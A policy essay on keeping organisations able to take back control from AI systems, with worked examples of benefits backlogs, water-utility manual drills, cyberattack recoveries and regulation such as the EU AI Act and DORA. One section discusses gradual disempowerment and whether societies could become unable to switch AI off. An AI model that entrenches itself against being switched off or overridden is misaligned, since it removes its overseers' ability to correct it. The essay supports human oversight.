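4. Decide again. Where one fault explains a whole group of cases, the office can reverse them together, as Australia did with averaging. For the rest, the official should reach a decision before seeing the program's result, and the letter should give the reason. In 2016 a federal judge ordered Arkansas to explain cuts in plain terms, with specifics about the person's health.
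5. Repay without waiting for people to apply, and add interest. Some will also have borrowed money or paid for care themselves.
6. Publish the new rule in enough detail for an outsider to recalculate a result. Australia's legal rules spell out two layers of the aged-care algorithm but not the regression equations in the third. The government published more in October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it wasn't yet clear whether experts could reproduce results from it. The Robodebt Royal Commission also recommended consulting advocacy groups before such changes, according to a copy of its recommendations released by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry.

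The interim rule is the hardest choice. Continuing the last payment is the quickest option, needs no new assessment and spares people a sudden loss. The office should use the last payment made before the faulty decision, or it will preserve the cuts that the court objected to. Continuing payments also costs less than officials may fear. If an office pays 100,000 people £400 a month, and 10,000 of them should now get £100 less, it overpays £1 million a month out of £40 million.

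New applicants have no last payment to repeat. A flat amount suits them because the office can pay it on the day they apply. It works better for cash than for care, since 20 hours of care a week is far too little for someone on a ventilator and more than some people need. Two or three flat rates, chosen with a couple of simple questions, would avoid the worst mismatches.

Of the three options, only returning to the old assessment takes account of each person's needs. It requires trained staff, brings back the old inconsistencies and, as Arkansas found, may no longer be allowed. An office could reasonably continue payments for existing claimants, pay new claimants a flat amount, and use the old assessment only for people whom neither payment would protect. The office needs legal authority for all three in advance.

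### Working through the backlog

Suppose an office has to redo 100,000 decisions, and each takes 45 minutes. The work will take 75,000 hours, or a year for 50 people who each work 1,500 hours. If they take the cases in random order, the people who suffered most will wait six months on average. If they start with the 5,000 worst cases, those people will all have a decision in less than a month.

New applications will keep arriving in the meantime. If 2,000 arrive each month and also take 45 minutes each, they will occupy 12 of the 50 staff, and the other 38 will need nearly 16 months to clear the backlog. The number of days without the system (*D* in the earlier cost formula) therefore depends partly on how many people the office can spare.

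Deciding similar cases together helps more than overtime. If 40,000 of the cases share one clear fault, the office could check 400 of them by hand and reverse the rest together. That would leave about 45,000 hours of work, which 30 people could do in a year. Another AI system could gather each file and draft a decision. If that cut the time per case to 15 minutes, the full backlog would take 25,000 hours. But 15 minutes has to be enough time for the official to disagree with the draft, or the office will repeat Michigan's mistake. Some court rulings may not permit AI drafting at all.

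### A monthly sample decided by people

Preventing a backlog is easier than clearing one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* urges agencies to be ready to check an automated result when there is a serious question about it. This is sound advice, but it relies on somebody raising the question. An office can look for errors itself by having people decide a random sample of cases every month without seeing the program's answers, and comparing the results.

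Suppose the program in the backlog example decides 10,000 cases a month, so the backlog of 100,000 cases built up over ten months. Each month, officials decide 200 random cases themselves, which takes 150 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. If the program gets 5% of cases wrong, the first month's sample should contain about ten errors, and the chance that it contains none is tiny. If the office catches the problem then, it has 10,000 cases to reopen instead of 100,000, which takes 7,500 hours instead of 75,000. Ten months of sampling would have taken 1,500 hours.

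Rarer faults take longer to find. If 1% of cases are wrong, a month's sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% are wrong, the chance is 18%, and a full year of sampling still has about a 9% chance of missing the fault. The office should therefore add extra cases from groups where an error does the most damage, such as people whose support the program has ended altogether.

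Officials disagree with one another, so a disagreement with the program isn't always the program's error. To measure how often officials disagree, two of them could decide 50 of the cases separately. If they differ in 8% of cases and the program differs from them in 9%, that is little sign of a fault. The direction of the disagreements also matters. If the officials and the program disagree on 20 cases, and the officials would have paid more in 18 of them, the program is very probably too strict.

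The sample also keeps officials able to take over from the program. If 50 officials share 200 cases a month, each decides four, which takes about three hours. This keeps them familiar with the forms, the law and the kinds of lives that the forms describe badly. Where the law doesn't let their decision replace the program's, as in Australian aged care, they can still send the case for review, and the running total would give parliament the error rate it lacks.

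## Practising manual operation, and what real emergencies have shown

A benefits office can have people decide 200 sample cases a month while its program handles the rest. The work is harder to divide at a waterworks, because each pump changes the pressure at the others. Someone eventually has to switch the scheduler off to find out whether people can keep the water flowing.

### Designing a drill that measures something

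If the water utility records only that "everyone did well" in a drill, it can't use the drill to estimate how difficult it would be to take back control from the AI system. It needs to record how long each task took and what went wrong.

The utility should start with one function, such as pump scheduling, and decide how much service it is prepared to lose. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber security and signals intelligence agency, advises infrastructure operators to identify their critical customers and set a service target based on those customers' needs, such as gallons of water a day. The utility's target might be that no household loses water, the dialysis clinic keeps its normal pressure, and the tank never falls below 4,000 cubic metres. If the tank reaches that level, the drill has failed and the scheduler takes over again.

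A manager then switches the scheduler off at 2 p.m. on a working day, so that the drill runs into the evening peak. The duty operator knows which week the drill is in, but not the hour. To be safe, the utility can fill the tank to 12,000 cubic metres beforehand. That gives the town six hours of supply instead of the minimum of three, but it doesn't shorten the drive to the pumping station, so the times recorded are still realistic.

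An observer times each step. Suppose the results are these:

| Step | Plan | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the scheduler has stopped | 10 min | 25 min |
| Decide to take control back | 20 min | 15 min |
| Drive to the pumping station | 60 min | 70 min |
| Start the pumps and confirm that the tank is filling | 30 min | 55 min |
| **Total** | **2 h** | **2 h 45 min** |

With the tank at its minimum, the operator would have restarted the pumps with 15 minutes to spare, not the hour the utility had planned. The utility could recover the other 45 minutes by keeping another 1,500 cubic metres in the tank, which would cost about £11,000 a year at the earlier rate. But the observer noted that the operator spent 20 minutes looking for the key to the pump cabinet, and that the alarm that sounds when the scheduler goes silent was too quiet to hear. A spare key and a louder alarm would recover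 most of the lost time and cost almost nothing.

The drill should continue into the second shift, so if shifts are eight hours long, about 12 hours is right. The second crew inherits pump settings it didn't choose, from tired people who may not have written down their reasons. Laptop batteries run out. Work also piles up when people do it slightly too slowly, as crew assignments did at Southwest, and the backlog may still look harmless after two hours.

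Throughout the drill, the observer writes down everything people could not do. Perhaps nobody could tell the power company how much electricity the pumps would need the next day, or log in to the screen that shows the clinic's water pressure. Each problem needs a deadline and a named person to fix it, and the crew should repeat the failed step after the fix.

Drills are much less useful for estimating how often a takeover will succeed. A crew that succeeds 60% of the time, the earlier guess for unpractised operators, has a 13% chance of passing four drills in a row. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%, the utility would need 29 successes in a row, which would take more than seven years of quarterly drills.

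### Cheaper exercises and what they miss

A full switch-off is the most expensive way to practise. The costs below are rough guesses for the same utility.

| Exercise | Cost | Risk to service | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top discussion, half a day | £1,000 | None | Unclear authority, missing contacts | Whether any equipment works |
| Simulator, one day | £2,000 | None | How people diagnose rare faults | Stuck valves, wrong records, errors in the simulator |
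| Partial switch-off, one pump for a day | £2,500 | Low | Real travel times, broken controls | Links between systems, full workload |
| Full switch-off, one day | £6,000 | Moderate | Workload, shift handover, hidden links | Problems that take months to appear |

In a table-top exercise, the people who would handle an emergency sit together and talk one through. Clayton Whitacre, an engineer at a Minnesota power company, recommends adding such a discussion to every control-centre drill in *Adding Realism to Back-up Control Center Drills*, published by MRO, a regional grid-reliability body. He lists questions that ordinary drills seldom raise, such as who may order the switch, what that person would need to know first, how anyone would find it out, and what happens if the key people are away. Discussing these for an afternoon is probably the most useful exercise in the table for the time it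 takes, since a utility that can't answer them will waste part of any live drill.

Partial switch-offs are good for finding broken equipment, but they can make operators overconfident. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically isolating all vital systems together, because testing only one or a few may not reveal everything they depend on. It lists logins, backups, storage and the time signal among the services that control systems often share with office networks. Operators might run Pump 3 by hand without trouble while the office network is up, but be unable to monitor it when the network is down.

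A supermarket chain would face the same trade-off. It could ask planners to order by hand for five shops for a week. This would test their judgment at little risk, but it wouldn't show whether the warehouse could cope with handwritten orders from 500 shops.

### When the computers went down

Real emergencies last much longer than drills. All five cases here were cyberattacks that deprived the victims of ordinary computing, not planned takebacks of control from AI. An attack comes without warning and can disable email, records and logins, which a planned takeback would leave working. But in most of these cases, people had still been making many of the decisions the service depended on before the attack, whereas people who take over from an AI may have to relearn how to make them.

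On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine within about half an hour. The attack affected about 225,000 customers, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). It also damaged some of the digital controls needed to restart the system remotely. But many substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, so crews drove out and restored power by hand within six hours, E&E News reported. IEEE Spectrum's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* also attributes the quick recovery to the grid's fairly limited automation.

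Two months after the power came back, US officials reported that the distributors were still running their networks in a constrained way. The outage was also small for a national grid, as SANS and E-ISAC point out, so it doesn't show that crews could restore a whole country by hand. Some observers of the later war have again credited Ukrainian operators' skilled use of manual controls, along with good security habits and foreign help.

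Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, shut down its whole IT network after a cyberattack on 19 March 2019 and switched to manual work that day. Staff pulled reference manuals out of filing cabinets and phoned retired colleagues. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* reports that they also used old PCs, fax machines and Post-it notes. Four of the five business areas produced close to normal amounts, though Hydro says this took labour-intensive workarounds.

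The fifth area, which makes shaped aluminium parts, was at 70–80% of normal production after a week. One of its units, Building Systems, was almost at a standstill, according to a company update in Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M*. Running a furnace that makes the same metal every day takes less information than filling thousands of different orders, which may explain the gap. BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record* makes the related point that the manual fallback was never shown to handle normal volumes or the full complexity of orders.

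The attack cost Hydro about NOK 800 million, according to BTW Media. DNV's *Frontline Insights* gives $70 million, or about NOK 600 million at the time. Hydro's early estimate for the first full week was NOK 300–350 million. If the larger total is right, around two-fifths of the cost came in that week, so even a slightly faster start would have saved a lot of money. The full recovery was slow because Hydro had to check and clean every PC and server and rebuild the encrypted ones from backups.

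The municipal water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, had a much easier time in November 2023, when attackers disabled a controller at a booster station that maintains water pressure for two townships. An alarm alerted the staff, who took the automatic system offline and ran the station by hand. CISA said there was no known risk to the drinking water. This is the case most like the invented waterworks, but it involved a single station, and the authority did not say publicly at the time how long the takeover took or what it cost.

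When logistics systems fail, people mostly have to take over the handling of information. United Natural Foods, a wholesaler that supplies Whole Foods and many other American grocers, found intruders in its network on 5 June 2025 and shut systems down. It shipped what it could with manual workarounds and took about three weeks to restore electronic ordering. In July, it told investors that the attack would reduce its sales by $350 million to $400 million. It usually sells about $1.8 billion of goods in three weeks, so if the whole loss fell in that period, it kept roughly 80% of its sales. That average doesn't reflect the harm to a shop that received nothing in the first week.

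The Japanese brewer Asahi had a longer emergency after losing its domestic ordering and shipping systems on 29 September 2025. Six breweries restarted within days, but the beer couldn't leave until staff processed the orders, which they took by phone, by fax and in person. They did this for two months, which few organisations plan for, until electronic ordering came back in December. Asahi said its October sales were a little over 90% of the previous year's for beer and other alcohol, but only about 60% for soft drinks. The company expected normal deliveries only by February 2026.

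### Will the same things help in ten years?

Old equipment, retired staff, paper procedures and spare people all seem to have helped, though nobody can rerun the emergencies without them to confirm this. Further automation threatens each in a different way.

Utilities can lose manual controls through ordinary replacement, because new switchgear may come without a manual handle unless they ask for one. Kauffman's *The ‘MacGyver Project’* describes a US power industry plan for running the grid without its digital systems, which depends on preserving hand-operated switches. Nigel Stanley of TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, said in Archer News' *Retro ideas for the smart grid spark controversy* that going back to manual controls was a poor way to deal with cybersecurity risk. He is right that a handle does not keep attackers out, but it reduces the damage they can do if they get in. It works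 just as well when the reason for taking back control is a court ruling or a misbehaving AI.

Retired staff are the least likely to be available. Someone who retired from Norsk Hydro at 65 in 2019 will be 82 in 2036, and many people retiring by then will have spent much of their careers supervising software.

Paper procedures can last indefinitely, but they go out of date whenever an engineer changes a setting without reprinting the page. An organisation can easily check whether they are current by allowing only the paper copy during a drill. An AI model running on a disconnected laptop could help people search a long manual, if someone has also kept the laptop's copy current.

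Spare people are the hardest to keep, because organisations often automate in order to employ fewer people. *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, by the security company Dragos, says the 2015 attack affected more than 50 substations. If ten crews had to visit 50 substations and each visit took an hour including the drive, they would finish in five hours. Five crews would take ten hours, even if they were excellent and every switch worked. Asahi could ask people in other jobs to take orders, but few of a power company's office staff can safely close a high-voltage breaker, so a power company has to train its reserves in advance.

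### What official exercises and guidance require

NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality* already requires grid operators in North America to be able to move to a backup within two hours of losing their main control centre. They must test this every year, running the backup for at least two continuous hours and recording how long the move took, a measurement most drills lack. The two centres must not depend on each other for the functions that the rules require. But the backup centre may use the same kind of software as the main one, so operators can pass the test without doing anything by hand.

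The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) says operators should be able to cut their vital systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while keeping critical services going. It warns that people will probably have to do by hand whatever automated processes used to do between those systems and the outside networks. Three months is about as long as the 90-day case in the earlier cost estimates, and roughly a thousand times as long as the two-hour grid test. The guidance asks for regular tests, but not for a rehearsal lasting the whole three months.

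In May 2026, CISA advised operators to plan for "weeks to months" in isolation, Cybersecurity Dive reports. They should assume that phone networks, the internet and suppliers would be unreliable in a conflict, and practise the switch to manual operation. CISA has also begun pilot assessments of whether particular operators could manage it. The regional offices that support this work have lost many staff, although CISA has permission to hire 329 people across the agency.

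An isolation test shows whether people can manage without an AI scheduler only if isolation stops the scheduler. One that runs in a supplier's data centre would stop as soon as the utility disconnected it. One that runs on a computer inside the isolated network would keep working, so the utility has to switch it off as a separate part of the drill to give operators any practice at working without it.

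GridEx, the largest of these exercises, has power companies in North America respond to an invented series of cyber and physical attacks every two years. Graham's *GridEx VIII* reports that more than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, up from about 250 in 2023. Small utilities can now use a packaged version with two short scenarios, or a slide deck for a table-top discussion. They can count either towards rules that require them to test their incident plans every 15 or 36 months, depending on the standard. These options have probably brought in companies that would otherwise have done no exercise, but a table-top discussion can't reveal equipment faults such as a seized switch.

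NERC published its lessons from the exercise in March 2026, according to the American Public Power Association, and plans the next exercise for 2027. Drones were among the subjects. Utility Dive reports that companies wanted clearer federal guidance and are reluctant to stop drones over their own equipment because of airspace rules and penalties. This is useful to know before an attack, but it has little to do with manual operation.

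Liberty Eclipse, a yearly exercise on Plum Island off New York, is closer to a live drill. Idaho National Laboratory describes it as full-scale, hands-on training for power companies and officials. Using a separate site lets them practise losing functions that nobody should switch off on a live grid. However, the exercise doesn't test each company's own wiring, records and staff rota, where many unexpected problems arise.

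No official exercise appears to have switched off an AI system specifically. The closest published example is probably DeepMind's, which alternated daily between its cooling AI and conventional rules. This tested the rules thoroughly but hardly tested the human operators.

### How a good result can mislead

Whitacre had taken part in many drills before a real event forced his company to use its backup site, and he found that the drills had lacked realism. Before a drill, staff had time to check that the servers were running, the network connections were open and the right people were in place, but in a real event they had no such time. A drill prepared this way measures only how long a takeover takes once some of the work has already been done.

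Whitacre advises against surprise drills, although they are the obvious way to stop crews from preparing in advance. In his experience, an unannounced switch to the backup site can cause more instability and chaos than it is worth. Telling the crew the week but not the hour is a reasonable compromise, as long as a second operator knows the plan and can stop the drill. The utility should also ban special preparations, or at least have the observer record each one. If someone charges the emergency laptop the day before, the utility should count that as a failure in the report.

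Managers also like to hold drills at quiet times, when one pump may be enough for the whole town. It makes sense to begin at night and move later drills towards the evening peak. The observer should record demand next to every result so that nobody compares an easy drill with a hard one.

The choice of people can distort the result even more. Suppose the same two experts out of twelve trained operators run every drill. If the rota is random, the pair on duty will include neither expert on 68% of nights, so the drill results describe only about a third of the nights in the year. Choosing drill participants at random would produce worse results but a much better estimate of how the operators on duty would perform in an emergency.

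A drill achieves little if nobody acts on what it finds. A simple check is to count how many problems on this year's list were also on last year's. If eight out of ten are the same, the organisation needs to fix them before running another drill, for example by buying a missing key, correcting a phone number or training the night shift.

### The risk of the drill itself

Some managers refuse full drills because a drill could itself cut off people's water or power. *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), from the large US grid operator PJM, describes two incidents that lend this concern some support. In one, maintenance on a control centre's backup power supply knocked out a firewall and blocked grid data. In the other, a connection failed, two servers each began acting as the main one, and the grid-control software ended up being restarted from scratch. Neither was a drill, but drills involve the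 same seldom-used equipment and the same risk that two systems will both act as the main one.

Isolating systems also creates risks. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that disconnected systems miss security updates, and that staff may introduce malware on the memory sticks they use to move data.

Whether a live drill is worth the risk depends on how likely it is to cause disruption. Suppose each full drill has a 1% chance of causing a day of disruption, which would cost the utility and the public £130,000 in total. Four drills a year would then have an expected loss of £5,200, on top of £24,000 in direct costs. The earlier estimate valued readiness at up to £186,000 a year, which leaves plenty for training and records. But if the chance were 25%, the expected loss would be £130,000 a year, and the utility should repair its fallback and practise on a simulator before running a live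 drill.

This calculation slightly undervalues drills, because a fault that disrupts a drill existed before it. A stuck valve is a nuisance during a drill at 2 p.m., when the tank is full, extra staff are present and operators can switch back to a working scheduler, but it could leave the town without water during a real attack at night.

The utility can reduce the risk by starting with a table-top exercise, then operating one pump manually, then all of them, and by postponing the drill if a storm is coming. During the drill, the scheduler can keep calculating without controlling the pumps, so that it can take over again within minutes. A benefits office can run an even safer drill, in which staff work out a day's payments by hand and compare them with the program's before any money goes out.

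Some managers will still refuse to switch the scheduler off for 12 hours, even with a full tank and a week's notice. They should assume that they also wouldn't switch it off if they thought there was a 20% chance of a fault. Their plans should therefore use the unprepared utility's takeback cost of £1.46 million, not the prepared utility's £440,000.

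## Who pays for staying ready: incentives and rules

A utility that is afraid to switch its scheduler off for 12 hours probably got into that position through years of reasonable budget decisions. Control becomes hard to take back, without anyone intending it, because the people who save money by neglecting readiness are rarely the ones who deal with the consequences.

### Why organisations spend too little

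Suppose a full readiness programme would cost the water utility £120,000 a year. By the earlier estimates, readiness is worth up to £91,000 a year to the utility and another £95,000 to the public. The programme is therefore worth its cost, but a utility that counts only its own benefit will turn it down.

Timing makes this worse, because the scheduler saves money from the first month, whereas readiness helps only when something goes wrong. If the chance of a serious takeback is 5% a year, a manager who stays four years has an 81% chance of leaving before anyone needs the programme. By cancelling it, that manager could claim £480,000 in savings and leave a successor with the higher takeback cost.

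Competition also discourages organisations from spending money on staying ready. Suppose two companies each bid £10 million a year to run a city's benefit payments, which would leave a profit of £300,000. If one spends £150,000 to keep people able to do the work by hand, it must raise its bid or give up half its profit. A water utility doesn't compete for customers, but it can face much the same pressure when a regulator compares its costs with those of other utilities.

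Each new delegation also looks small. Suppose the utility's board has to approve any commitment above £100,000, and ten departments each hand over a task that adds £50,000 to the takeback cost. The total rises by £500,000 without the board hearing about it. The true increase may be higher, because all ten departments could be counting on the same two experienced operators as their fallback. A single register of fallbacks would show this overlap, and the board could limit the total takeback cost as it does debt.

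The earlier cases fit this explanation. Canada counted the savings from Phoenix before it knew whether the system worked, and Denmark's tax agency let experienced staff go without working out how many it would need. But these cases are well known because they went badly. Organisations that prepared well rarely attract a public inquiry, so nobody knows how common underspending is.

### Could society become unable to switch AI off?

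In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect tireless AI agents to rival a skilled workforce, and countries with more AI chips to outcompete others. They warn that these incentives could eventually make whole societies so entangled with AI that switching it off would no longer be a realistic choice.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more broadly that people could lose influence even if no AI seeks power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work instead, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Losing influence in one area then weakens people in others, for example when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to shape the law.

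*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies the idea to lost skills. Once an institution's human capacity falls below a threshold, rebuilding it has to compete for money with urgent crises and AI that already does the job, so a rational institution won't pay for it. In Sahoo's simulation, capacity reaches that threshold in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards such as ways for people to contest decisions. These times depend on the rates Sahoo assumed, so they aren't a forecast for any real institution.

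The argument has several steps, and the evidence for them varies a lot. Most of it comes from conventional software.

| Step | Evidence from infrastructure and public services |
|---|---|
| Organisations delegate because it saves money | Strong, as with Google's cooling and Canada's payroll |
| They lose the records and skills needed to replace the system | Good for records, mixed for skills |
| They keep running a system they want to stop | Some, as when Denmark couldn't switch EFI off at once |
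| Competition forces the rest to follow | Weak, though the reasoning is plausible |
| Many organisations get into trouble on the same day | Good for shared failures, little for a shared loss of skill |
| The loss becomes permanent | None |

Shared failures do happen. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. But most of these organisations recovered within days, in many cases because technicians deleted a file by hand on each machine.

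Most of the organisations in the earlier cases also recovered, even if it took years. The Finnish accountants relearned their work, and Denmark paid for a new debt collection system. This counts against Sahoo's claim that rational institutions won't pay to rebuild, but it doesn't refute the entanglement argument, because these organisations had outside help. The accountants could hire the program's former supplier, and Norsk Hydro could phone its retired staff. If every organisation had depended on AI for thirty years, there might be nobody left who knew how to do the work.

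The political part of the argument goes furthest beyond the evidence. In Arkansas and in Australian aged care, the law stopped officials from making decisions they used to make, which shows that a rule can keep a decision delegated even when people still have the skill to make it. But in both places, people fought the rule through courts, an ombudsman or parliament, and these institutions still responded. The infrastructure record doesn't show what would happen if the institutions stopped responding.

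A society would also rarely need to switch off all its AI at once. Replacing the schedulers at a hundred waterworks one at a time is much easier than replacing them all in a week. The hard case is a serious flaw in a model that most of the waterworks use, because many schedulers could then need replacing at once.

Organisations can prepare without settling this debate, because bankruptcies, cyberattacks and court rulings already justify a moderate amount of readiness. The entanglement argument matters more to governments, which could track whether taking back control is becoming more costly across a whole sector. Sahoo also proposes protecting budgets for long-term work so that they can't be spent on crises, which would be sensible for a training budget even if the simulation is wrong.

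### The case against staying ready

The case against readiness is strong, and it gets stronger as AI improves. Where a machine is safer than a person, practising by hand can harm people. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 76 more patients per 1,000 with AI than before it. If the AI caused that whole difference and such doctors had to do one examination in five without it, about 15 in every 1,000 patients would be left with a polyp that the AI would have helped find.

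Duplicate staff are expensive too. The waterworks needs seven extra people for manual operation. Employing them purely as a reserve would cost £350,000 a year at £50,000 each, nearly twice what readiness is worth to the utility and the public combined. The same money could replace old pipes, which burst far more often than suppliers go bankrupt.

Societies have also given up many manual skills with few regrets. Lifts no longer have attendants, and nobody could run a national telephone network with switchboard operators. When one telephone network fails, people use another, and machines are often backed up by other machines in this way. If AI keeps improving while people get less practice, a human fallback will look worse every year, and training people for it will seem harder to justify.

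An easy override can also do damage. An operator who distrusts the scheduler may switch it off when it is right, and will do so more often if it is easy and nobody asks for a reason.

These are good arguments against some kinds of readiness, but not against exercises that put nobody at risk, such as writing a pumping plan before seeing the scheduler's, or against training maintenance staff who already have other work. Some societies have also regretted giving up a skill. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern about attacks on GPS. This was fairly easy because the method was still in books and other people still taught it.

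The lift attendant and the pump operator differ mainly in what happens when their machines fail everywhere at once. People can take the stairs for a week, but a town can't go that long without water.

The case against keeping people ready to take over therefore applies where a person would be too slow, as in balancing a grid's frequency, or where a tested conventional controller is good enough, as in cooling an office building. It also applies to medical tasks where patients risk a worse result each time a doctor works without the AI, though doctors can still practise on recorded cases. For a supermarket's nightly orders, a few planners who can adjust last week's list are probably enough.

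The case for readiness applies to slower, essential functions that need judgment in unusual conditions, such as planning a town's pumping after a burst main or restoring a grid after a blackout. It applies to benefits and public budgets for an additional reason. Even if AI makes fewer mistakes, somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake, and officials who have never decided a case will struggle to tell whether the program is carrying out the policy voters chose.

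### What the rules require in late 2026

Few binding rules ask whether an organisation can manage without its AI. The table compares five that cover at least part of the problem.

| Rule | What an organisation must have | Does it have to test running without the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Trained people who can override and stop the system | No |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) | A risk management policy | No |
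| New York's order on utilities' AI (2026) | A report on AI uses and policies | No |
| NERC's standard on backup control centres | A backup centre, tested every year | Only if the backup doesn't use the same AI |
| DORA, the EU's financial resilience law | Tested plans for leaving IT suppliers | Partly, since the replacement may be another AI |

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, and AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Warehouse ordering isn't on the list. The Act also leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people, so it wouldn't have covered systems like Robodebt.

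It is hard to say whether the Act would cover the water scheduler. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation or automation, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier would describe the scheduler as a way to save energy, yet the town could run out of water if the scheduler failed while the tank was a quarter full.

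*Recital 55*, an explanatory passage in the Act, makes the scheduler less likely to count as a safety component. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. On this reading, the more a waterworks depends on an AI system to keep the water flowing, the weaker the case for calling that system a safety component. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the Commission's draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway" into the high-risk category.

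The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them. *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, by the law firm Cooley, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as infrastructure and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It gives 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but the original Act applied that date to systems already on the market before the main deadline.

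The timing creates an incentive to buy early. Cooley explains that once a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A waterworks could therefore install an AI system in 2029 that never had to meet those duties. The exclusion for optimisation software may also cause confusion, because Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* dates it to 2 August 2028, eight months after the infrastructure duties begin.

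Where the Act does apply, its rule on human oversight covers the AI system and the people who watch it. The current text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override or reverse their output, and stop them with a button or similar procedure that leaves them in a safe state. At the waterworks, a button that stopped the pumps safely might satisfy this even if nobody on duty could start them again by hand. Another article lets suppliers use backup plans to make their systems robust but doesn't require it.

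The European Commission's *Article 26* page says the organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a waterworks, because in January the logs might no longer cover the summer peak. The July amendments also softened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their employees' understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

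Article 26 gives organisations one indirect reason to prepare. If they have reason to think that normal use of the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must suspend its use and tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. The article makes no exception for organisations that can't operate without the system, so a water utility with no working fallback could have to choose between breaking the law and cutting off the water.

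Montana's law only requires an organisation whose critical infrastructure is wholly or partly controlled by AI to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST. The organisation can write the policy after it starts using the system, and a plan prepared under federal rules counts instead. The law doesn't require anyone to show that the infrastructure can run without the AI. The bill's short title referred to shutdowns of AI-controlled infrastructure, and some summaries still describe the law that way, which makes it sound stronger than it is.

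New York's regulator ordered utilities in September 2026 to list their uses of AI and disclose their policies and procedures, which it will compare with accepted frameworks for AI governance, Utility Dive reports. The order's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so a careful utility might include older optimisation software. The regulator named "functional brittleness" among its concerns, but the reported requirements don't include testing whether utilities can run without the AI.

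Utilities must file twice a year, so the regulator could easily add a few questions. For each system, it could ask when the utility last ran the service without it, for how long, and how long the takeover took. Many utilities would have to answer "never", and the regulator would learn more from that than from a long policy document.

NERC's yearly test of backup control centres already produces such measurements, but for a different kind of failure. If grid operators expect to be without their primary or backup centre for more than six months, they have six months to submit a plan for restoring it. A rule for AI could copy the yearly test and require operators to switch the AI off in both centres.

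The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. When an outside IT service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its own business. The firm must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives, which can include bringing the work in-house.

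Of the five rules, DORA comes closest to requiring firms to be able to take back control easily. But its exit plans need only be "sufficiently" tested, which could mean a discussion around a table, and a bank could plan to replace one AI with another. The exit plans also cover only outside suppliers, although firms must test their wider continuity plans every year. Extending a similar duty to water and power companies would be a modest step, because their suppliers already have to help financial customers meet it. DORA still requires less than CISA's voluntary guidance, which recommends a non-AI fallback for any process that uses AI.

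### Ways to pay

If a rule requires readiness, someone still has to pay for it. For a utility with a regulated price, the simplest way is to add the cost to the tariff. The water utility's £120,000 a year would cost each of 80,000 households £1.50 a year. As a precedent outside AI, the New York State Public Service Commission told electric utilities to include their proposed investments in protecting the grid from climate change in their rate cases, the proceedings that set what customers pay (press release, *PSC Approves Utility Climate Change Resilience Plans*, 2024).

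But tariffs can favour the wrong kind of readiness. Many regulators let a utility earn a profit on the equipment it buys but recover only what it spends on staff. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a similar rule encourages a company to buy too much equipment. A utility might therefore buy a second control room when it needs twelve trained operators. The regulator could avoid this by paying a fixed sum each year for a successful drill watched by an outsider, and letting the utility decide how to achieve it.

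Insurance could reward readiness without a regulator. With a 5% yearly chance of a serious takeback, an insurer would expect to pay the unprepared utility £73,000 a year and the prepared one £22,000. It could offer a discount of up to £51,000 a year to a utility that sends in its drill results. But unless the policy also covers claims from the utility's customers, the discount won't reflect harm to the public. Insurers also often limit their cover for events that hit many policyholders at once, and a shared AI system could cause such events.

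If a utility's insurance policy pays for damage from a fault but not for a precautionary shutdown, the utility has a reason to leave a suspect scheduler running. Some cyber policies cover voluntary shutdowns, and an organisation that relies on AI should ask whether that includes switching off a system it only suspects is faulty.

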